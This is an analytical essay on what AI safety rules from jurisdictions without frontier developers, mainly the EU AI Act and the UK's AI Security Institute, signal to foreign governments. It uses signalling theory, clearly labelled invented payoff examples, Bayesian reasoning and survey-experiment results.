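# The signal value of AI regulation from jurisdictions without frontier developers

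## The question, the regulators and the signalling terms

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models. The European Union has the strictest binding safety rules for such models, but no company based there trains models at the same level. The governments of the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Brazil also write laws, guidance or strategies for technology that companies elsewhere develop. Such rules have domestic purposes, chiefly protecting the people who live under them, but foreign governments also read them and may draw conclusions about what the regulating government intends and believes. Signalling theory, a part of economics and international relations, can help assess whether those conclusions are sound, because it studies when one party's conduct gives another good reason to change its mind.

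If the US government forbade American companies to train models beyond a certain level of capability without proof of safety, it would give up revenue, military options and perhaps its lead over China. An official in Beijing could reason that no government accepts such losses lightly. If the EU adopted the same rule for every model on its market, most of the companies that had to slow down or do extra work would be in California. The EU might suffer in other ways, such as delayed products or a quarrel with Washington, but its position in the race would hardly change, because it does not have much of a position to lose. The rule would therefore have a low race cost for the EU, where race cost is the AI capability, relative to rivals, that a regulator gives up by adopting a rule. The question is what, if anything, the EU would show others by adopting the rule.

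One view is that AI regulation from a jurisdiction without frontier developers signals very little, because restraint is easy when other people bear the burden. Another is that the EU has bound powerful foreign companies whose government may retaliate. On this view, the EU's willingness to run that risk is informative, even if it isn't evidence of how the EU would act in an AI race.

### Who hosts the frontier

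A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are American examples. A non-hosting regulator is a jurisdiction that makes AI rules but is home to no or very few frontier developers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter, checkable definition. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no developer headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, according to published outside estimates. The threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (2025). The more basic test is whether a state can regulate at the point where a model's capabilities are set. A government can in principle forbid a training run by a developer on its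 territory, but when the developer is elsewhere, its main power is to control access to its market after the model has been made.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable proxy for frontier status, but it stays fixed while the frontier moves. A company could cross it years after the leaders did and still be well behind them, and a company with better methods could come close to the leaders with less compute. Three companies are near the boundary in any case.

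Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues treat the two countries as boundary cases and place both companies below the frontier threshold on estimated compute. That classification seems right, but it does not make the EU's race cost zero. EU law imposes its heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, so a European company can fall short of the frontier and still be subject to them. If the EU has any chance of producing a frontier developer, those duties affect that chance.

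Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it is based in London but owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Schwab and colleagues count the UK among the non-hosting jurisdictions. On the headquarters criterion, this holds if Google is considered the developer but looks doubtful if the London laboratory is. The more basic test does not settle the matter either. Parliament could legislate for researchers and offices in London, but how much of a model's training the law would reach depends on where Alphabet keeps its hardware and does the work, and Alphabet could move both. The UK therefore has more to lose from strict rules than most non-hosting regulators, including jobs, tax revenue and a concentration of expertise that few countries have.

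Foreign governments might not see that loss as British restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go. The analysts connected DeepMind's abilities with the power of the American state. British ministers do not talk as if the UK hosts a frontier industry either. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October 2026 that much of the technology that will shape the country's economy and security is being developed abroad, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. It is fair to treat the UK as a non-hosting regulator, with some qualification.

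### What the EU and the UK have

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Providers of the top tier, called systemic-risk models, have added duties on safety and security. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The added duties include assessing the models' systemic risks, subjecting them to adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave) and reporting serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how providers can show compliance, and the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises them. The duties also apply to companies based abroad that put models on the European market.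 Schwab and colleagues examined four areas in twenty jurisdictions: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. Only the EU has binding AI law that is not limited to a single sector in all four. (A Brazilian resolution also covers all four, but only for the courts' own use of AI.) South Korea is the only other jurisdiction where they found binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess risks.

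The UK has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, probes their safeguards and measures how much they would help someone who meant harm. The institute has no statutory mandate, and companies decide which models to submit. Schwab and colleagues counted twelve binding British provisions that touch general-purpose AI, but these are in two acts, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the provider of a model. The government announced more measures in October 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the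 House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed what was missing, including statutory powers for access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

### The vocabulary of signalling

An example from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) is enough to introduce all the signalling terms. A student applying for a doctorate writes that she is serious about research. The admissions committee cannot see whether she means it, and an applicant with no interest in research could write the same sentence. If she has already taken graduate courses as an undergraduate, the committee has more evidence.

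The student is the sender and the committee is the receiver. Her type is the hidden trait that the committee wants to learn, here whether she is serious. The courses are a costly signal: they inform because an applicant without the trait would find months of hard work too high a price for a better chance of a place. If only serious students take the courses, the types act differently and the committee can tell them apart, an outcome that economists call separating. If the courses are so easy, or the place so valuable, that everybody takes them, the types act alike and the transcript is useless as evidence of seriousness. This is pooling. (The types also pool if nobody takes the courses.)

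Let *g* be what a sender gains from being believed and *c* what the signal costs that sender. The types separate when *c* is no greater than *g* for the serious sender and greater than *g* for the other one. The size of the cost therefore does not determine separation by itself. An act that costs the serious sender little can separate the types if it would cost the other type more than that type would gain, and a very costly act can fail to separate them if both types would still find it worthwhile.

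With AI rules, the sender is the government that acts, and the receiver is another government that reads the act as a message. The type of most interest is whether the sender is seriously concerned about catastrophic AI risk, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that people can no longer control.

Governments differ from students in ways that weaken the analogy. Patell and Guest stress that the standard models hold a state's type fixed, whereas officials leave office and those who stay change their minds. A law passed by one set of people may then be poor evidence about their successors. EU laws also come out of bargaining between the Commission, the Parliament and the member states. Some of them may have wanted a clause out of fear of catastrophe, while others voted for it for quite different reasons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that applied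 signalling theory to AI in 2023, also notes that some signals are unintentional. A foreign audience can learn something from what European legislators did even if they did not have that audience in mind.

### Four kinds of cost

Before Quek's paper, scholars of international relations mostly worked with the two kinds of costly signal that James Fearon set out in 1997. Quek noticed that these differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Each property has two possible values, so there are four possible kinds of signal, including two that Fearon's division left out.

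Sunk costs are costs the sender has already incurred and cannot recover whatever it does afterwards, such as the money a government spends on building a laboratory to test AI models. Installment costs are costs the sender will incur in the future whatever else it does, such as the yearly salaries of the laboratory's engineers. Tied-hands costs fall on the sender only if it fails to follow through. For example, a regulator that announces when it will start fining providers who break the rules damages its reputation if the date passes and it fines nobody. Reducible costs are costs the sender incurs at once but can offset later by following through. A regulator that trains inspectors and pays for technical standards before its powers begin makes enforcement cheaper, but wastes the money if it never enforces. The student's graduate courses are also a reducible cost, as is packing one's bags when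 threatening to move out after a quarrel, another of Quek's examples.

Real signals usually combine types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an installment cost. He also distinguishes installments that the sender cannot escape from those it might stop paying. A regulator's budget is the second kind, since a later government can cut it, so a receiver should give it less weight.

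CSET's examples for AI include public commitments to test models (tied hands), licensing and registration requirements (sunk), continuing verification of AI systems (installment) and work on standards (reducible). These examples are harder to apply when the regulator's jurisdiction has no frontier developer, because a cost counts as the sender's signal only to the extent that the sender bears it. If the United States licensed frontier models, most of the burden would fall on American companies and so on the American economy, whereas much of the burden of similar EU rules falls on foreign companies. The EU still bears the administrative costs, the burden on firms such as Mistral, whatever Europeans lose through more expensive or later products, and any retaliation.

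### Three messages

A foreign government could infer at least three things from a strict AI rule. Each concerns a different trait of the sender, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

"We are not racing" is a reassurance, mainly for a rival that fears being overtaken. Patell and Guest examine a related problem for the United States: how it could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They distinguish such signals of restraint from the more familiar signals of resolve. Race cost is the relevant quantity here. When a leading state holds back, observers see it decline an option it had. A non-hosting regulator mostly lacks that option, and its rivals know this before it passes any law. They might learn more from its spending, for instance on computing centres or subsidies for a domestic developer, than from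 the duties it places on companies in another country.

"We believe the danger is real" expresses a belief about AI that a government can hold whether or not it could ever build a frontier model. But strict rules could have other motives, such as consumer protection, help for domestic firms or leverage in trade talks. The content of the rules is some evidence of which motives are behind them. Across their twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found eleven provisions that name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a risk to assess. Six of these call for assessment before release, and five of the six are in EU instruments. All five provisions on loss of control that apply before release are also European. South Korea's framework act, which binds providers, names no catastrophic danger. A legislature interested only in consumer protection would not have needed to mention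 loss of human control. Still, it is easy to write a danger into a legal text, and some of the European detail is in the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it.

A receiver may accept that the EU is sincerely worried and still reasonably ask what the EU knows that the receiver does not. The UK has no statute, but its warnings may deserve more attention in this respect because its institute tests models from the leading companies. ITPro reported in October 2026 that the institute again had access to major American models before their release. A government that has examined the models can include information in its warnings that is not available from published research.

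"We will hold your companies to this" is a threat, or at least a promise of enforcement, addressed to developers and the governments that host them. The hidden trait is resolve: whether the regulator will still act when a large company threatens to withdraw a product or the US government threatens tariffs. Hosting no frontier developer matters less for this signal, since enforcement can harm the regulator itself. Of the evaluation bodies Schwab and colleagues found in eleven jurisdictions, only the EU's AI Office can act on what an evaluation shows. The UK has placed no duty on providers that it could enforce in this way. Doubts about the EU's resolve are still common. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and points to repeated delays in implementing the AI Act.

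Even firm enforcement would leave the question about racing open, because a government that has fallen behind has a motive to slow the leaders whether or not it fears their models. It might well join the race if it saw a chance of winning.

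## What theory says about rules that cost the regulator little

The separating condition comes from the economist Michael Spence, who showed in 1973 that a degree can distinguish able job applicants from others even if the course teaches nothing useful for the job, provided that studying costs the able applicants less. James Fearon applied similar reasoning to relations between states in 1997. As Patell and Guest summarise his account, a sunk cost does not change the relative value of a state's later options, so observers can learn only from the state's willingness to pay it. They learn nothing if a state of the other type would have paid it too.

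When the EU gives up little by adopting a rule, the rule's value as evidence therefore depends on how well a government of the other type would have done by adopting it.

### Pooling and separating in an invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict AI rule is worth 2 at home to any government, because voters like consumer protection, and 5 more to a government seriously concerned about catastrophe. An unconcerned government then legislates if the cost is below 2, and a concerned one if it is below 7.

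| Case | Net gain, unconcerned | Net gain, concerned | Who legislates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race cost of 1 | 1 | 6 | Both (pooling) |
| Race cost of 4 | −2 | 3 | Concerned only (separating) |
| Race cost of 1, expected retaliation of 3 | −2 | 3 | Concerned only (separating) |
| Race cost of 1, retaliation of 3, applause of 3 | 1 | 6 | Both (pooling) |
| Race cost of 8 | −6 | −1 | Neither (pooling) |

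A loss affects a government's decision in the same way whether it comes from the AI race or from somewhere else. A capability leader might lose 4 in the race by passing a rule and the EU only 1, which is the case for dismissing the EU's rules. But if the EU also expects to lose 3 to foreign retaliation, its total loss is 4, and only a concerned government would pass the rule. If European voters also enjoy seeing their leaders confront foreign companies, and this is worth 3 to either type of government, it cancels out the retaliation. Concerned and unconcerned governments would then both pass the rule, so passing it would not distinguish them.

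The gap between the two governments' payoffs is 5 in every row. A cost that falls equally on both lowers their payoffs by the same amount, so it cannot change the gap. The rule is informative when one payoff is above zero and the other is below it, which happens here at any common cost between 2 and 7. Below 2 both governments legislate, and above 7 neither does. If the gap were zero, no common cost would separate the types, so the size of the cost determines only whether an existing difference between them becomes visible.

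The example leaves out any benefit from being believed. Suppose a reputation for taking AI risk seriously is worth 3 to either type, perhaps because it brings a seat at international negotiations. An unconcerned government would then accept a cost of 4 to get that reputation, and the types would separate only if the cost were between 5 and 10. So the more a reputation for concern is worth, the more a rule has to cost to be good evidence of concern.

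Retaliation also counts as evidence of how much a government values a rule only if the government expected it. If European legislators thought in 2024 that Washington would leave the AI Act alone, a foreign government should not treat their vote as a sign that they were willing to risk tariffs. Later threats would bear on later decisions, such as whether to keep the Act and enforce it. What the EU has in fact suffered or conceded is a separate matter. Even a willingness to endure retaliation would not show why the EU values the rule. A government that cared nothing about catastrophe but a great deal about its right to make its own laws might also value the rule at 7.

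Domestic applause weakens a signal for a related reason. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers come to believe an adversary's reassurances, argues that they look for signs that the adversary's leaders have risked their own political position, in particular by giving up some control over domestic politics. A commissioner who becomes more popular by fining a Californian company has taken no such risk, but one has taken some by keeping a rule while European manufacturers complain that they cannot get the latest models.

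If licensing requirements are a sunk cost, as CSET classifies them, they are a common cost in the example, which can reveal a difference between types but not create one. CSET also defines costly signals as acts that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its promise, which fits tied hands better than sunk costs. That definition is still useful for assessing a regulator that hosts no frontier developers, because passing a licensing law may cost it almost nothing, while backing down from the law could embarrass it internationally. A receiver who considers only the cost of passing the law will overlook that potential embarrassment.

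### Why "we are not racing" is nearly empty

A state that is not in a race will find it hard to show that it is willing to hold back in one. According to the political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), trustworthy states can reassure a mistrustful rival if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

A simple trust game shows how mistrust can stop two states from cooperating even when both would like to. The states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, for instance by cutting their arms. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets −0.9. The state that cheated it by refusing gets 1.5 if it is untrustworthy, so it prefers cheating to cooperating, but −0.1 if it is trustworthy. If *p* is a trustworthy state's confidence that its partner is also trustworthy and will cooperate,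 then cooperating is worth *p* − 0.9(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth −0.1*p*. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when *p* is at least 0.45, and below that level even a trustworthy state will refuse.

States can overcome this problem by playing more than one round. A trustworthy state can take a risk in the first round that most untrustworthy states would not, because it values the cooperation that may follow and has no expansionist plans that the risk could disrupt. Arms cuts are a good signal of this kind because they hurt a state more if it intends to use the arms.

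Scholars disagree about how often states can credibly signal good intentions. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about one another, while their opponents think a rational, well-meaning state can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to make. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes this dispute and examines it in a laboratory experiment.

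A regulator without frontier developers has a different difficulty, which is that it has little to give up. A government with no missiles cannot reassure its rivals by agreeing to dismantle them, even if it means well and its rivals are rational. Similarly, if a government that wants to race on AI would gain 20 from winning and has a probability *q* of ever being able to win, a strict rule that took it out of the race would make it give up an expected 20*q*. (The numbers are again invented.) A government with no wish to race would give up nothing. If *q* is 0.5, as it might be for a leader, the gap between the two types is 10. If *q* is 0.02, the gap is 0.4. The rule's other costs, including inspectors' salaries, late products and tariffs, fall on both types alike, so increasing them a hundredfold would not widen the gap. In principle, these shared costs could still separate the types if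 they were just high enough to deter only the government that wants to race, but with such a narrow gap, an observer would need implausibly precise knowledge of the government's payoffs to tell.

The chance *q* is not zero for the EU, which has Mistral, and it may be higher for the UK, which has Google DeepMind's London laboratory. It can also change. If a European company reached the frontier and the EU kept its duties in place, those duties would be much better evidence of restraint than they were when the EU adopted them.

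Patell and Guest give another reason to doubt that spending can create this kind of trust. They adapt Fearon's model to a state, A, that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning a lasting ability to secure the outcomes it prefers in every area of power. A is either restrained or aggressive. Its rival, B, cannot see which, and must decide whether to start a preventive war that would reduce each side's payoff by *c*. If B does not attack, an aggressive A can exploit its advantage for a gain of *V*.

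Suppose A tries to reassure B with a sunk cost. Avoiding the war is worth *c* to a restrained A, so it will accept a sunk cost of up to *c*. An aggressive A avoids the war and also gets the prize, worth *V*, so it will accept up to *c* + *V*. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive type therefore also deters the restrained one. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs cannot separate the types in this setting. Their conclusion follows from the separating condition, because the aggressive type gains more from being trusted.

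Patell and Guest get a somewhat better result for tied hands, in which A incurs a penalty *m* only if it exploits its advantage. If *m* is at least as large as *V*, even an aggressive A leaves its advantage unused. But both types then make and keep the commitment, so B is safe without learning anything about A's type. For the types to separate, the penalty has to be at least *V* + *c*, and Patell and Guest also have to assume that an aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it fears the war.

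The distinction between changing a state's incentives and revealing its type is useful for the AI Act, even though no one is contemplating a preventive war over it and a rival would gain little from trusting the EU more on this point. If a European company ever reached the frontier, the Act's duties would already apply to it, and European leaders who wanted to race would have to repeal them in public or break them. That modest tied-hands cost might slow such a race a little, but like the penalty *m*, it would not reveal whether those leaders wanted one.

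Two difficulties that Patell and Guest raise for the United States apply to the EU in a milder form. The power-shift problem is that a signal sent today has to be evidence of how the sender would act once it is much stronger. A financial penalty that would be serious now could be trivial to a state that powerful AI had made rich. Similarly, how Europe acts while it is weak is poor evidence of how it would act if it were strong. The type-shift problem is that intentions change, and may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. European legislators have never had to choose between a lead in AI and their safety rules, so their votes in 2024 are at best indirect evidence of how they would choose.

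Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to exploit an advantage. The EU's lack of a frontier developer has much the same effect, although nobody chose it for that purpose. It probably reassures rivals with or without the AI Act.

### When the rule is missing

So far, each type of government has been either certain to legislate or certain not to. Real governments do not know each other's payoffs, and bargaining, elections and bad luck all affect whether a law passes. It is more realistic to give each type a probability of legislating and ask how far a reasonable observer should change its mind.

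Let *p* be the observer's initial belief that the government is concerned, *a* the probability that a concerned government legislates and *b* the probability that an unconcerned one does. By Bayes' rule, the belief after seeing the rule is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). Suppose, again with invented figures, that the observer starts at 0.5 and that for a government with a low race cost *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6. The rule raises the observer's belief only to 0.6, because an unconcerned government might easily have passed it too. If there is no rule, the belief falls to 0.2, because a concerned government with a low race cost would very likely have passed one.

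For a capability leader, suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1. A rule then raises belief to about 0.86, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 0.31. An observer should read less into a leader's failure to legislate than into a bystander's, because the leader might have been worried and still have found a rule too burdensome.

The asymmetry arises because the bystander gives up little by making the rule. An observer's beliefs after the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is, have to average out to the initial belief. With the first set of figures, the observer expects a rule three times out of four, so a rule can shift the belief only slightly and the absence of one has to shift it a lot. For the leader, a rule is the surprising outcome, so it shifts the belief further. The contrast is starker for a sceptical observer. If the initial belief is 0.2, the bystander's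 rule raises it to about 0.27 and the leader's rule raises it to 0.6.

Repealing a rule can damage a government's credibility more than never adopting it. Suppose a government adopts a rule that was easy to adopt, and an observer raises their estimate of the probability that the government is concerned to 0.6. The government then repeals the rule, which a concerned government would do with probability 0.1 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.4. The observer's estimate falls to about 0.27, well below its level before the rule was adopted. The size of the drop depends on the pressure the government faced. In the earlier example, the rule was worth 7 to a concerned government, so even a concerned government would repeal it under pressure worth 8. Repeal during a ruinous trade war would therefore be weak evidence of indifference, while repeal after a few complaints from industry would be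 strong evidence.

CSET calls sending several signals at once multivalent signalling and warns that the signals can complement or contradict each other. Bayes' rule shows how they combine. A rule that is 1.5 times as likely to come from a concerned government as from an unconcerned one is weak evidence of concern by itself. If the government also did something three times as likely to come from a concerned one, and the two acts were independent among concerned governments and among unconcerned ones, the combined ratio would be 4.5. An initial probability of 0.5 that the government is concerned would then rise to about 0.82. A rule that demands little of the regulator may therefore be useful evidence when read alongside the government's other acts.

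This reasoning depends on non-hosting regulators usually legislating, but Schwab and colleagues found binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess risks in only two of their twenty jurisdictions. Under the invented figures, about fifteen would have had them. The more likely explanation is that a rule with a low race cost may still not be worth making if the regulator's market is small enough for foreign developers to ignore, though it could also be that very few of these governments are concerned. Suppose a concerned government legislates with probability 0.15 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.05, which would give about two laws in twenty if half the governments were concerned. A rule is then more informative than its absence, the reverse of the earlier result, because a rule raises belief from 0.5 to 0.75 and a missing rule lowers it only to about 0.47.

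The EU is not typical of the twenty jurisdictions, because its market is large and its institutions produce a lot of regulation anyway. The first set of figures is probably more accurate for the EU, but the second seems more accurate for Brazil or Japan, where the absence of a statute is only weak evidence of indifference.

The UK is an intermediate case. Companies care about its market, so the lack of a frontier statute is stronger evidence of low concern than it would be in a small country. But the UK could also lose DeepMind's London staff, which gives even a concerned government a reason not to legislate. If a concerned British government would legislate with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.3, the lack of a statute should lower the probability that the government is concerned from 0.5 to about 0.42. The work of the AI Security Institute could easily outweigh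 this small effect.

Real observers may not weigh evidence as even-handedly as Bayes' rule requires. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found a negativity bias in a survey experiment on the American public, who took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility. The asymmetry described above would affect even an unbiased observer, but the two could reinforce each other if foreigners regard the loosening of a safety rule as hostile. *Price of Peace*, which used two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, starts from the objection that costly signals are open to interpretation, because people more readily accept information that fits what they already believe. On this view, an American official who thinks that the EU regulates out of envy will take the AI Act as confirmation.

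### Advice from an interested party

That official's suspicion has a basis in theory. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert examined how a decision-maker should treat advice from someone with a known bias. An adviser who favours a project will recommend it in most circumstances, so the decision-maker learns little from that recommendation. Advice against the project is more informative, because only strong evidence would have overcome the adviser's bias. Calvert showed that a biased adviser could therefore be more useful than a neutral one.

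Kydd applied a related idea to mediators in 2003. A mediator who cares only about peace has a motive to tell one party to a dispute that its opponent will fight rather than give way, whether or not this is true, because a frightened party is more likely to settle. A mediator who shares the party's interests would not urge it to make unnecessary concessions, so the party can believe that mediator's warning more readily than a neutral mediator's.

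If the EU gains from slowing foreign AI companies, it is like Calvert's adviser with a project to promote. It would warn of danger and impose duties in most circumstances, so its warnings and duties are weak evidence that the danger is real. By the same logic, relaxing the rules would go against the EU's interest, so foreign governments should take it as a strong sign that the EU had examined the evidence and found less danger.

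The EU, however, has mixed interests in restricting foreign developers. The AI Act can keep a model off the European market or make it more expensive to offer there, but it cannot stop a Californian company from training the model and selling it elsewhere. European businesses, hospitals and governments are among the company's customers and would lose out if the model reached Europe late. The Act would benefit European AI companies only if it held them back less than their foreign rivals, and the threshold for its heaviest duties is poorly designed for that purpose because it can catch European models too. Legislators who wanted only to handicap the leading companies would have done better to set the threshold as high as California's, though they may not have been able to foresee how European companies would compare.

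On the opposite reading, the EU buys foreign AI, hopes to produce its own, and wants growth, so it is biased against strict rules. The duties it has imposed are then advice against its own interest, which makes the Act better evidence of concern. Any relaxation is less informative, because an adviser who benefits from looser rules would recommend them in most circumstances.

The two readings therefore attach opposite weights to the same events, and observers should apply the one they hold consistently. American critics who dismiss the Act as protectionism should be impressed when the EU relaxes it. Europeans who present the Act as a sacrifice cannot expect much credit for their judgement when they retreat from it in the name of competitiveness. Both readings are presumably partly true, since the EU contains companies, parties and member states with different interests. Individual provisions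 can help to show which motive was behind a rule. A duty that applies to Mistral as well as to OpenAI is better evidence of concern than one that is unlikely ever to apply to a European company.

Kydd's point about mediators counts against the EU in Washington, where officials may doubt that it cares about American interests. The same point might favour the UK. British ministers want American investment, have avoided binding duties on developers and have a large AI laboratory to protect. If such a government warned Washington that a model was too dangerous to release and wrote that warning into law, American officials would find it hard to attribute the move to hostility or commercial advantage.

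### Why domestic rules can still build trust

The reassurance models above mostly concern foreign policy acts such as cutting arms, but most of what governments do is domestic. In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic choices are often the better signal. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, such choices can provide evidence of a state's international intentions without exposing it to exploitation by a rival it cannot trust. This is the most promising way a rule with a low race cost might still be informative, because it does not require the sender to give up power.

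The argument needs two conditions. First, a government's preferences about the domestic policy must be correlated with its preferences about international cooperation, or foreigners could infer nothing about the latter from the policy. A moderate correlation is enough in the model, although a stronger one makes the policy more informative. Second, the choice must be fairly independent, meaning that the government's gains or losses from it depend mainly on its own preferences and not on what the rival does. Even then, a government that adopts a policy it dislikes gives up the one it would have preferred, so it has a reason to choose according to its actual preferences.

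McManus and her coauthors add independence to the two-round trust game as a number from 0, where a state's first-round payoff depends on its rival's choice in the usual way, to 1, where the rival's choice makes no difference to that payoff. A trustworthy state will cooperate in the first round even if it is certain that its rival will not, provided that independence exceeds *k* / (1 + *k* − *L*), where *k* is the loss from being cheated and *L* is what a trustworthy state gets from cheating. With the payoffs used earlier, *k* is 0.9 and *L* is −0.1, so the threshold is 0.45. Above it, trust can begin to grow even between states that are almost sure at the start that the other has bad intentions. The first step can also be large. In arms control, a small cut may go unnoticed and a big one may be too dangerous, but a government can make a sufficiently independent domestic reform as ambitious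 as it likes.

Their main historical case is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. He released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. The government also loosened censorship and legalised private enterprise. American and British leaders treated these reforms as evidence that Soviet aims abroad were changing, and some did so before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was signed in December 1987. Kydd had earlier identified that treaty as the first important costly signal. The timing supports McManus and her coauthors, but it is hard to say how much trust the reforms would have created without the treaty, in which Gorbachev also made large concessions.

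In the model, a state may also act alone if it has an independent choice available and the other state does not, knowing that the other will not reciprocate at once. After the military coup in South Korea in 1961, the new government repressed communists and pushed through economic reforms while Washington withheld recognition and aid. By October the American ambassador was reporting that the regime offered "much hope", and its leader, Park Chung-hee, visited the White House before the end of the year. The repression reassured Washington because it matched American aims in the Cold War. A government with other aims would have drawn a different conclusion. Similarly, officials in Beijing and Washington could interpret the same European AI law quite differently.

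Like South Korea, the EU has legislated for frontier developers without waiting for the United States. But the AI Act is less independent than a reform of land use or social welfare, because its effects on the EU depend on whether foreign companies comply or withdraw their products, and on how Washington responds. The British approach is even more dependent, since the AI Security Institute can test only what companies let it test. Neither is a purely domestic choice in the model's sense, although European users would still benefit from safer products if the United States declined to regulate.

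A law's signal value also depends on whose preferences it reveals. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' domestic choices can shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. Gorbachev and Park each had a great deal of control over policy, but no single leader made the AI Act. A foreign government trying to predict how the EU would negotiate over AI may therefore learn less from the Act than from the views of the people who would do the negotiating.

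The correlation is the weakest part of the argument. A taste for strict AI rules may well go together with a willingness to join an international agreement on AI safety, since a government that accepts testing and incident reporting at home has less to lose from accepting them by treaty. But that taste is a poor guide to whether the government would race if it could. The EU also regulates many technologies that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe, so an observer might explain the Act by a general fondness for regulation. In the invented example, this fondness is part of the 2 that any government gains at home. Suppose instead that voters and businesses thought the rule would slow growth, so that legislating was worth −1 to an unconcerned government and 4 to a concerned one. Only the concerned government would then legislate, even with no race cost. The AI Act should therefore be better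 evidence of concern the more unpopular it is in Europe, provided that the EU keeps it.

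## What experiments on costly signals found

These arguments depend on receivers reasoning about a sender's costs roughly as the models describe. Experiments can test this because researchers set the cost of a signal and can vary it while keeping everything else the same. Most of these experiments concern military threats, so they are more relevant to whether the EU can convince others that it will enforce its rules than to whether it can convince them that it would stay out of an AI race.

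### Low costs and high costs

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in four survey experiments, one for each kind, with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. All participants read that Country X had a territorial dispute with Country Z and had threatened war if Z did not withdraw. They also read how much the threat cost X, which was randomly set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

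The experiments differed only in when X paid: beforehand with no refund (sunk), over time (installment), only if it backed down (tied hands), or beforehand with a full refund if it carried out the threat (reducible). The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Costless (0) | Low (2) | High (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
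| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a costless threat, a high sunk cost raised credibility by 0.85 points and a high tied-hands cost raised it by 0.46. Installment costs raised it by 0.35, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147), although a high installment cost raised credibility more than a low one (p = 0.040). Reducible costs had the largest effects, raising credibility by 0.93 when the cost was low and 1.84 when it was high.

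For the other three kinds, a low cost slightly reduced the ratings, by 0.43, 0.27 and 0.15 points. None of these falls is statistically significant by itself, but a rough pooling based on the published ratings and p-values gives a fall of about 0.28 points, with a p-value of about 0.06. This is only weak evidence that a low cost lowers ratings, but fairly good evidence that it doesn't raise them.

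If foreign officials reacted as the participants did, a rule that required little sacrifice from the regulator would convince them no more than a speech would, and might convince them less. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal could reveal a lack of resolve, and Quek takes the results as support for this. Participants could see that X had accepted a cost of 2 when it could have accepted 10.

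That explanation does not fit the EU very well, because the EU could not have chosen a high race cost. An observer who understands this has no reason to judge the EU unfavorably for the low cost. An official who expects Washington to retaliate against the EU might also put the total cost of the AI Act well above 2. The explanation fits the UK better, since the British government could have put duties on developers and has so far decided not to.

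The result for reducible costs needs some caution. When the cost is 0, all four versions describe the same situation, because X pays nothing and recovers nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than most of the effects in the table and too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the wording must have mattered a good deal. The reducible version started with the lowest rating and had the most room to rise, but it only matched tied hands at the high cost and was slightly below it at the low cost. Reducible and tied-hands costs also give X the same incentive, since backing down leaves it 2 or 10 worse off than following through. It is safer to conclude that people believe a threat when backing down would be expensive than that small reducible costs are especially convincing.

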